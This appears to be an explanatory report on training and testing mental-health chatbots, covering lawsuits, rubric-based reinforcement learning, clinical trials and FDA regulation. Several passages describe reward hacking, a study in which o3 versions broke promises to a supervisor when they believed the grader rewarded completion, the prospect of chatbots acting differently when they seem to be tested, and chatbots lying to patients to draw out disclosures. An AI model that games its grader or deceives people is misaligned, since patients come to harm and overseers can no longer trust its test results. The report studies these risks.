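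According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and other subjects. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate that version. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, tested the new version and said in October that some protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

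The suits are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails, because the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which cases to bring and which messages to quote. They are more useful as accounts of how a long conversation can go wrong, which tests of single replies cannot show. OpenAI's own figures are also relevant to the suits over GPT-4o. They suggest that much better replies were possible, since clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies to difficult conversations about suicide a year and a half after that model's release. It is much harder to establish whether OpenAI could have achieved this earlier and whether better replies would have prevented any of these deaths.

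In July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the coordinated group had reached 33 suits by 1 December.

A central question in the lawsuits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective design even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If courts agreed, those claims would be ruled out, and the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence and show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

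## Clinical rubrics as the reward: TherapyGym and simulated psychiatric intake

A grader that checks a whole conversation against a clinical rubric can deduct points for a question the chatbot never asked. Comparing two replies can't penalize that omission if both replies make it. In 2026, teams at Stanford and Google DeepMind trained chatbots with rubric-based rewards of this kind. Both teams used language models to play the patients and grade the conversations, because training takes thousands of conversations and nobody would yet trust the chatbot with real patients.

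### How TherapyGym works

Huang and colleagues built TherapyGym, the Stanford system, around the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. They started with 106 patient profiles and used a language model to expand the set to 13,093. Each profile gives the patient's history, core beliefs, ways of coping and current situation. In one, a man who believes he is worthless gets stuck while building a website, starts to think the project isn't worth continuing, and looks for validation on social media.

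During training, a language model with four billion parameters plays the patient. The chatbot, Qwen3-4B, is about the same size. The two exchange ten messages, five each, which the team considers roughly equivalent to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. A larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then grades the dialogue, and the reward is

reward = sum of (skill score / 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety flags).

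The sum covers nine skills, each scored from 0 to 6. The team dropped the scale's other two skills because clinicians disagreed too much when rating them. One was guided discovery, which is central to CBT. The flags mark the four unsafe behaviours described earlier, such as failing to address a crisis.

GRPO compares four dialogues with the same simulated patient. Every word the chatbot wrote in a dialogue gets the same advantage, so a good question in its second message and a clumsy remark in its fourth are reinforced or discouraged equally. The main run used 17,920 graded dialogues and cost about $700 at public prices, mostly for the judge.

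How much the safety penalty counts is unclear because the printed formula adds the nine skill scores, while a chart caption calls the reward a weighted average. With addition, raising one skill by a single point adds 0.167 to the reward, which more than offsets the penalty for failing to address a crisis. With averaging, one such failure offsets more than five one-point gains. Averaging better fits the team's report that penalties of 0.2 and above often made the reward negative early in training. The untrained model had an average skill score of 0.16 and about 1.5 flags per dialogue, so a penalty of 0.2 would make its reward negative only with averaging.

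### What improved, and what didn't

Two CBT-trained clinicians, both co-authors, rated 20 dialogues from the original model and 20 from the trained one without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 1, average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57. These figures come from the newer version of the paper and revise the 0.10 and 0.60 in the February 2026 preprint by Huang and colleagues. Average safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20, but this average combines four quite different failures.

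| Share of dialogues with the failure | Clinicians, before training | Clinicians, after | LLM judge, before | LLM judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives medical advice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fails to address a crisis | 50% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Fails to address abuse | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Fails to address functional impairment | 80% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

The clinicians still found an unaddressed crisis in about four of the trained chatbot's 20 dialogues. With so few dialogues, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Failures to address abuse did not decrease. The judge was more lenient than the clinicians towards the trained chatbot, though not towards the original one.

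The penalty clearly reduced violations. When Huang and colleagues trained the chatbot on skills alone, the average violation rate found by the judge rose from 0.38 to 0.43, whereas training with the penalty lowered it to 0.13. Training on skills alone also raised crisis failures from 60% to 70% of dialogues, even though the average score for skills such as setting agendas and asking for feedback more than tripled. The penalty did not lower the skill score, which was 0.59 with it and 0.53 without it.

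The judge's skill scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.56 with clinicians' ratings, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.58 between the two clinicians. This means that clinicians disagree about much of what the judge rewards.

The preprint reported that the judge was 99% accurate on safety, but the newer version's breakdown is less favorable. Clinicians marked a crisis failure in 26 of 97 benchmark dialogues. The judge caught 21 of them but also flagged 31 of the 71 dialogues in which the clinicians saw no such failure. If it made errors at the same rates in training, a dialogue with a real crisis failure lost 0.081 of reward on average and one without lost 0.044. The effective penalty for ignoring a crisis was then about 0.037, little more than a third of the nominal 0.1.

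The starting score of 0.15 may also make the gain look larger than it is. The researchers prompted the original model only to act as a professional CBT therapist working online and to be colloquial and concise. It had no instruction to set an agenda or assign homework, and its scores on both were close to zero. When the researchers used a program to improve the prompt without changing the model, the average across all eleven skills rose from 0.20 to 0.47. GRPO reached 0.61, so better instructions alone achieved about two-thirds of its gain. DPO, with the same reward and about the same number of graded dialogues, reached only 0.31.

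Two other results raise doubts about what the scale measures in such short conversations. Fine-tuning the model on real therapists' words lowered its score to 0.14. The judge also graded 133 sessions led by human clinicians, and those that outside experts had labelled high-quality averaged 0.41, below the trained chatbot's 0.61. These clinicians may not have been practising CBT, and they had no need to fit every technique into five messages. I think it is more likely that the chatbot learned to display many techniques quickly than that it became a better therapist than these clinicians.

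### Training a chatbot to interview psychiatric patients

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a larger simulation to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a different task, conducting psychiatric intake interviews by text. In an intake interview, a clinician takes a patient's history, considers possible diagnoses, judges how urgently the patient needs care and drafts an initial plan.

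The simulated patients' mood and openness change from one message to the next. A patient might hide an earlier suicide attempt until the chatbot has built some trust and asked directly. The training material included 48,243 invented psychiatric cases and some general medical cases, which were meant to help the chatbot recognise physical illnesses that look psychiatric, such as an overactive thyroid that causes anxiety.

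Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each interview. Leaving out some technical deductions, the reward was

reward = 3 × clinical score − largest penalty in group 1 − largest penalty in group 2.

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers diagnosis, management, communication, assessment and record-keeping. Group 1 includes recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient (3.0) and settling on a diagnosis too early (2.0). Group 2 includes missing a warning sign (2.0), failing to ask a critical question (1.5) and under-triage (1.5).

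These penalties are large enough to outweigh good interviewing. An excellent interview with a clinical score of 0.8 earns 2.4, but only 0.9 if the chatbot under-triages the patient. That is less than the 1.5 earned by a mediocre interview that scores 0.5 and gets the urgency right. However, only the largest penalty in each group counts, so a chatbot that has already missed a warning sign loses nothing more by also under-triaging the patient.

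Thirty-two psychiatrists tested the trained model by playing patients in 60 cases. Each case involved one conversation with the original model and one with the trained model, at least 48 hours apart. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. Both models had the same detailed clinical instructions, which makes this a fairer test of training than TherapyGym's main comparison.

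The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs, or 76.7%. It averaged 3.04 out of 5 for clinical skill, just above "satisfactory", compared with 2.32 for the original. The psychiatrists judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, up from 33.3% for the original. But they judged its recommended treatment both comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7%, up from 26.7%. Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, so the study has no measure of agreement between graders.

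For safety, the team wrote 256 deliberately difficult cases in which simulated patients hid a crisis behind a minor complaint, invented symptoms, or pressed for an unsafe prescription.

| Failure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for the patient | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Misses warning signs of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Under-triages an emergency | 30.5% | 12.9% |

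The trained model still failed to escalate in 33 of the 256 cases (12.9%). Because the cases were so hard, this rate is not an estimate for ordinary patients. The same model that had supplied the reward also graded these results, and no psychiatrist checked them the way the panel checked the 60 pairs.

That check matters because simulation exaggerated the benefit of training. Schmidgall and colleagues measured the gain as the average difference between the two models divided by how much that difference varied. It was 0.71 with psychiatrists as patients and graders, and 2.11 with language models in both roles. The simulated results also barely predicted which cases would improve most (correlation 0.09). Simulation correctly identified the better model, which is what training requires, but a developer could not use it to decide which patients the model is safe for.

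### Why filters miss an unasked question

Many chatbots have an output filter, a program that checks replies and blocks those with dangerous content. A filter can catch an unsafe prescription because the drug's name is in the text, but Schmidgall and colleagues point out that it has nothing to detect when the failure is something the chatbot left out.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help with his sleep and mentions that he has spent the week sorting out his late father's guns. The chatbot offers condolences, recommends a regular bedtime and suggests seeing a doctor if things haven't improved in a month. It fails by not asking whether he is thinking of killing himself, even though every sentence in its reply is harmless and the advice would be good for most people with insomnia.

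Under-triage is hard to filter for the same reason. "See your doctor within a month" is dangerous only if the person needs help tonight, and a filter can't detect that from the reply alone. A classifier that scans the user's messages, like those OpenAI uses, might do better, but many of the simulated patients revealed their crisis only if the chatbot asked, so when it didn't ask, the classifier would have had no disclosure to detect.

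Schmidgall and colleagues therefore recommend controls on the interview itself. A checklist outside the language model could prevent the conversation from ending until the chatbot has asked certain questions, and a second program could monitor the conversation for warning signs that the chatbot has not explored. A clinician would review the case before anyone acted on it. A checklist can confirm that the chatbot asked about suicide, but a patient may say "no" without much thought if the question is perfunctory.

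Even after training, the model left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of 127 ordinary simulated intakes, down from 96.9%. Most of these omissions were gaps in the history rather than missed emergencies, but they still matter because intake consists almost entirely of asking questions.

### Sixty turns against eight

Interviews in the trial with psychiatrists had no turn limit. The trained model took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original model, and the longest interview ran to 165 turns. The trained model therefore had far more chances to gather information.

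Some of the gain almost certainly came from asking more questions. The largest improvements were in taking a medical history and checking for physical symptoms, which require many questions. Learning to continue is a real improvement, because a clinician who stops after eight questions has done a poor intake. But there may be a much simpler way to get it, since nobody tested whether the original model would have done as well if a program had made it keep asking.

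Schmidgall and colleagues checked whether pairs with larger differences in length also had larger differences in score. The correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. But if most of the benefit comes from going from 8 turns to 30, and little from 30 to 100, the correlation would be low even if length explained the whole gain. A better test would stop the trained model after eight turns, or compare interviews of equal length.

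The simulated interviews suggest that 60 turns were not necessary. In those interviews, the trained model took a median of 16 turns and still raised its clinical score from 0.379 to 0.706, although a language model did the grading. The training reward also penalized interviews longer than 30 turns. The model evidently behaved differently in the trial, either because people played the patients or because the interface was different, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

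Long consultations are also harder on patients. A depressed person typing on a phone may give up after 20 questions, even though a psychiatrist acting a role will answer 60. The psychiatrists rated the consultation as a whole only slightly higher for the trained model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Intake is a different job from therapy

An intake interview is a single meeting meant to produce a provisional diagnosis and a decision about urgency. A psychiatrist who reads the chatbot's summary before seeing the patient has a chance to correct its mistakes. Therapy is supposed to change how someone thinks and lives over weeks or months. A person who uses a therapy chatbot at home may have no clinician.

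Intake and therapy both require asking about danger without frightening the person away, so the fall in under-triage is encouraging for therapy too. But asking 60 questions in a row would be bad therapy. The trial also included a standard questionnaire about the working relationship between therapist and patient, but the psychiatrists marked all of it as not applicable in 41.7% of interviews. Among the 21 pairs with usable answers, the two models scored almost the same. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether this training would help a chatbot build the relationship that therapy depends on.

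TherapyGym is closer to therapy, but it also stops after one short session. Its chatbot can earn points for assigning homework, even though there is no later session to check whether the homework helped the patient.

### Can a chatbot game a rubric?

A clinical rubric defines what counts as a good response, so it doesn't reward harmful advice just because some users like it. But the rubric may leave out something important, or the judge may score responses wrongly, and training can exploit either weakness. The first happened in TherapyGym when training left out the safety penalty. The skills in the rubric improved, but crisis failures became slightly more common.

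Huang and colleagues tested whether tricks that please the judge could explain the higher scores. When they inserted CBT terms into 320 sessions without trying to improve the therapy, the judge's average score fell very slightly, and making the replies longer did not raise it. Two judges from other companies also preferred the trained chatbot, and the gains held with two patient simulators that the team had not used in training. With both simulators, the score for guided discovery, which the reward left out, rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. An outside clinician who rated 20 of the sessions blind scored the trained chatbot much higher. Crude tricks are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although subtler ones remain possible.

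The psychiatric study shows clearer signs of inflated gains. When a model from OpenAI graded the simulated interviews instead of Gemini, the gain in reward shrank from 0.270 to 0.165. On the trial transcripts, Gemini preferred the trained model in 55 of 60 pairs, while the psychiatrists preferred it in 46. Gemini and the psychiatrists agreed on 68% of pairs, slightly less than the 72% expected by chance given how often each chose the trained model. The psychiatrists' ratings still showed a real improvement, but Gemini, which supplied the reward, overstated it.

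Other clinical dialogues give a more direct example of a policy taking shortcuts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter medical model to question a simulated patient and then choose an action. The reward was the value of that action minus 0.03 for each question. In a task about chest and abdominal pain, GRPO raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285, but the model asked fewer questions per case (1.8 instead of 2.5) and did worse on high-risk cases. The best possible strategy needed about 3.9 questions.

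That test had only two high-risk cases, so the last finding is little more than an illustration. A second task, about renewing prescriptions, had seven. Supervised training had first taught the model to ask careful questions. GRPO then cut the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3 and raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, while the reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The average rose because asking fewer questions gained a little reward on each ordinary patient, which outweighed the large losses on the few high-risk ones.

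Murphy and Saenz got better results on the pain task by adding credit for each question in proportion to how much its answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In a third task, too much credit led the model to ask more questions than the best strategy required. The length of an interview therefore depends heavily on how much the reward penalises and credits each question. Google DeepMind's reward had no penalty for the first 30 turns and penalised missing a critical question, and its interviews got longer.

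Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, as when Sword Health's chatbot came to begin most replies with "Okay". This can happen without the model representing the grader at all. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

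The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required.

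The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the results of this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

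A therapy chatbot with this tendency might ask about suicide whenever a conversation resembled a graded test, but be less careful with a real person whose messages did not. Its excellent test scores would then be poor evidence of how it behaved elsewhere. Rubrics are a particular concern because developers often use the same one for both training and testing.

For now it is only a possibility. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested, mostly coding tasks, and TherapyGym's small chatbot went through only 280 training updates. But the method Højmark and colleagues used would suit clinical dialogue. Researchers could teach one copy of a therapy chatbot that graders penalise questions about suicide while clinicians want them, teach another copy the opposite, and compare how often each copy asks them.

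Intake training carries a further risk because it rewards the chatbot for getting guarded patients to talk. Schmidgall and colleagues warn that unconstrained training could teach a chatbot manipulative shortcuts. It might falsely promise a frightened patient that nobody else will read the conversation. If the patient then disclosed a suicide plan, the interview could score as well as one that got the same disclosure honestly, unless the grader noticed the lie.

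## The Therabot trial: measuring whether patients get better

TherapyGym and Google DeepMind's intake study used simulated patients, so neither could show whether anyone's symptoms improved. Measuring improvement takes real patients and a comparison group. According to Valley News (2026), Therabot, built at Dartmouth College, was the first generative mental-health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial.

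### Who took part and how they fared

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had significant symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot on their phones and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

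Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed with these disorders, but the researchers had only screened them for symptoms. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the eating-disorder group was at raised risk and had no established disorder.

The table's figures come from The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial. The depression questionnaire is scored from 0 to 27. Effect sizes are differences between the groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

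| Outcome | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
| Average fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Effect size for anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Effect size for weight concerns | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

Dartmouth reported that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, but by week eight people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much. If the two groups began with similar scores, access to Therabot accounts for about 24 of those 51 percentage points, which is still a substantial benefit. The confidence intervals for anxiety and weight concerns are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger than the estimates.

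About 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot. On average they sent 260 messages on 24 different days and spent just over six hours with it. They rated their therapeutic alliance, meaning the trust and collaboration between patient and therapist, about as highly as patients in ordinary outpatient therapy do. Heinz told Valley News that some users were disappointed when the trial ended, and that his team ends each study with a formal hand-off. Researchers can't tell a useful bond from dependence by an alliance score alone, and some trials of companion apps measured dependence separately.

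### Demonstrations instead of rewards

More than 100 people spent three years writing hypothetical scenarios and evidence-based replies for Therabot, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). This got around the shortage of good therapists' replies that Zhang, Eack and Chen had described. The trial paper, which is the better authority, says the team fine-tuned a language model on the dialogues, though Valley News reports that they trained a model from scratch.

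None of these accounts mentions a preference model, PPO or training on users' ratings. Heinz did tell Valley News that Therabot "is optimized toward measures of human wellbeing", but he seems to have meant a goal rather than a reward signal. He also said that the team never optimises for engagement for its own sake and has never trained the model on conversations from its studies.

The trial is therefore not evidence for or against PPO. It suggests that imitating carefully written dialogues can be enough to produce a useful chatbot. TherapyGym found that fine-tuning on real therapists' words lowered its model's score, but that score came from an LLM judge, not from patients.

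If a developer continued training a chatbot like Therabot with PPO, it might give replies that no expert had written, and the Therabot trial would not establish whether those replies helped patients. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to either the original chatbot or the PPO-trained version, with the same supervision for both groups. No published trial appears to have done this.

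### The staff who read the conversations

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, for example when Therabot gave medical advice.

If Therabot sent one reply to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. This low rate includes only the errors that staff noticed and thought worth correcting, and it is easy to miss something that a reply left out.

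Therabot also had automatic safeguards. When it detected signs of suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Crisis Now reports that users could keep talking to the chatbot, which would try to provide crisis intervention itself. Heinz still thought the study team had to be ready to intervene, possibly at once. When the results came out, he said no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously in mental health".

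Staff intervened 28 times in a group of 106 people, so the trial tested Therabot and its staff together, and we can't tell from the results how Therabot would have done alone. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot that she has written goodbye letters. It replies kindly and shows the button, which she doesn't press. A researcher reads the exchange and phones her, and she agrees to stay with her sister. If she is less depressed at week eight, her score counts towards the chatbot's average, although the phone call may have mattered more.

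This level of supervision would be hard to provide for a popular app. A million people using Therabot at the same rate would send about 250 million messages, and staff would need to intervene for safety reasons about 140,000 times. It would cost less to have staff read only the conversations that a program flags, but they would not see the disclosures that the program misses. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every case within two hours and found none that required them to contact the person.

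### What a waiting list can show

People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. The season and answering questions about mood may also affect how they feel. These influences act on both groups, so comparing the groups largely removes their effects. Only seven people withdrew, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the difference. The trial is therefore good evidence that offering supervised access to Therabot reduced reported symptoms more than making people wait.

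The trial can't show why participants improved. The CBT techniques may have helped, but so may the daily reminders, the contact with staff, or having something friendly to talk to. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Those given Therabot may have reported feeling better because they expected to, and those told to wait may have reported feeling worse because they were disappointed.

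Treatment outside the trial also complicates the comparison. Senior author Nicholas Jacobson told The Dartmouth, in *Q&A with professor Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), that people on the waiting list were free to try other therapy. The trial could have underestimated Therabot's benefit if many of them did, or overestimated it if they put off looking for help because they expected to get Therabot soon.

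Jacobson has compared the improvements to those from a full course of the best in-person psychotherapy. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to a human therapist, so the comparison depends on other studies, whose patients may have differed in how ill they were or how likely to recover. Participants had also responded to an online advertisement, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree.

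Dartmouth College funded the work. Heinz and Jacobson have co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to market, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). As of July 2026, several more trials were finishing or about to start.

### Comparing a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT

An active control is a comparison group that also gets something to do, ideally with similar time and attention. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used one that addresses the main doubt about Therabot. They assigned 147 adults to ChatMind (a chatbot for solution-focused therapy), ordinary ChatGPT, or no treatment. The two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

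Depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, than with no treatment. Both effects were below the 3.3 points that the researchers consider clinically important. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety or wellbeing, and the two did not differ significantly on any measure.

So a chatbot designed for therapy may have little advantage over a general one for people with mild problems. The trial was too small to show that the two are equally good, since the confidence interval includes a moderate advantage for either one. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

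Participants reported no adverse events, but the researchers had excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. The researchers recruited partly through a wellbeing app whose parent company also owns ChatMind.

ChatGPT was running mainly on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on human preferences. The trial is therefore some evidence that a preference-trained chatbot can relieve low mood for a few weeks. It doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because nobody tested GPT-4o without it.

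### Larger, longer and less encouraging trials

Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes a trial of Kai, another conversational AI system. Anat Schoshani and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai, in-person group therapy or a waiting list. Kai's users improved modestly more than both other groups in anxiety, wellbeing and life satisfaction, and the differences remained three months later. Their depression improved more than that of students on the waiting list, but not more than that of students in group therapy. Kai did not help with symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

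This is stronger evidence than another comparison with a waiting list, because group therapy also provides attention and a reason to expect improvement. But students rated their own symptoms, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the follow-up.

By contrast, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a full year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) calls the product a health chatbot, so it may have offered less structured therapy than Therabot. Alternatively, early benefits may fade, which a trial lasting a few weeks could not detect.

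*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. In eight studies with 1,161 participants, the effect on anxiety was 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that rules out a benefit larger than about 0.15. Therabot's estimate for anxiety, 0.84, is far outside that range. Therabot may be a better chatbot, but its patients also had more severe symptoms than people in many app studies, and the trial compared it with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform.

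Studies without a control group can also report large improvements. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, but the researchers classified 57.2% of participants as not responding. Some of the improvement might also have happened without the chatbot, as it did for people on Therabot's waiting list.

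Some small trials analysed the conversations as well as measuring symptoms. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), 45 students practised mindfulness with a specialised chatbot, a general one or a web page. The tone of the text became more positive with the specialised chatbot than with the general one, but the students' own reports differed less. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues studied 60 Afghan women and found that closer matching of language style was associated with larger improvements.

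Positive tone and matching style are questionable rewards, even though a program can measure both in every conversation. People may write more cheerfully because they are already recovering, and Zhang and Ive's chatbot learned to echo its users when its reward included similarity.

### Why 106 people cannot reveal a rare harm

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of harm from chatbots. The reviewers concluded that nobody knows how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

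A trial the size of Therabot's can't show that serious harm is rare. Even if none of its 106 users had come to serious harm, the trial could not have confidently ruled out a risk of 2.8%, because there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases at that rate. Among a million users, a 2.8% risk would mean 28,000 people harmed. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of appearing in the trial.

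The number of crises is smaller still. Staff stepped in over safety 15 times, and even if Therabot had responded perfectly each time, its true failure rate in such cases could be as high as 18%.

A harm during a trial also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, because some people with depression attempt suicide whatever treatment they get. If a serious event normally affected 1% of patients and a chatbot raised that to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Supervision also makes harm harder to measure, because staff have to intervene when they see danger and so prevent some of the harm that an unsupervised app might cause.

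### After the model changes

A trial tests one version of a chatbot. Kuta and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o a few months before OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. The model kept its name after the update, but no one could have learned from the earlier results whether the new version was safe for a person with depression.

A small KL divergence from the tested version is not much reassurance either. Like an average reward, it is averaged over all messages, so it can stay small even when the replies to crises change greatly. Suppose crisis messages make up 0.05% of the total, and retraining changes only the replies to them, with a divergence of 10 on those messages. The average divergence is then only 0.005.

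The developer could instead randomly assign patients to the old or new version under the same supervision. If changes in depression scores vary about as much as they did in the Therabot trial, detecting an average loss of one point would take nearly 600 people in each group. Even a trial of that size would probably be too small to detect a change in how often the chatbot mishandles a crisis.

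## What regulators and safety tests ask for before release

Trials can miss rare failures. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much uncertainty to accept before release and how much to leave to monitoring afterwards, but only if the chatbot counts as a medical device.

### Medical device or wellness product?

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Intent depends largely on what the maker claims. An app marketed to treat depression is a device, while one marketed to help people unwind after work can be a wellness product, even if both run on the same model. The FDA could regulate some low-risk functions in between but chooses not to, a policy called enforcement discretion.

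General assistants such as ChatGPT mostly fall outside the device rules because their makers don't sell them as treatment. This creates an incentive to make vague claims, because a company that runs a trial and advertises a treatment for depression faces requirements that a companion app trained for engagement avoids.

The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for a mental health condition by September 2026. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from the maker of a wellbeing app, Moen (2026) found none among the 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices. The FDA has cleared narrower prescription software, such as Motivista for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not a conversational AI.

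### The FDA's proposals

On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed what evidence a prescription therapy chatbot for depression would need. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that the committee wanted an estimate of risk for each intended use at the outset. Its experts also stressed that a generative model's replies vary with context, so a single round of testing is inadequate.

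In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper covering all generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates a device's risk on two scales. One measures how independently the device acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision. The other measures how serious the harm from a wrong output could be. A therapy chatbot is hard to place on the second scale because the stakes can change within a conversation, as when someone asking for help with sleep hints at a suicide plan.

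The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how clinicians qualify. A developer would first run benchmarks of knowledge and safety, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the second step would not always require a prospective trial. Other options include actors playing patients, clinicians' reviews, and shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Shadow deployment would be a weak test of a therapy chatbot, because patients would not see its questions or respond to them.

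The comparison with a newly licensed therapist has limits because a developer can retrain a chatbot and keep its name. The FDA therefore asks about monitoring after release, including repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sample conversations. It might accept more uncertainty before release in return for this monitoring. According to Lenz, the FDA's device centre has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper does not explain how developers should work out the standards devices must meet.

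### Earlier access or stricter proof?

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that healthcare providers want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them.

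Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors and therapists, and a federal competence test for a chatbot therapist would be close to licensing.

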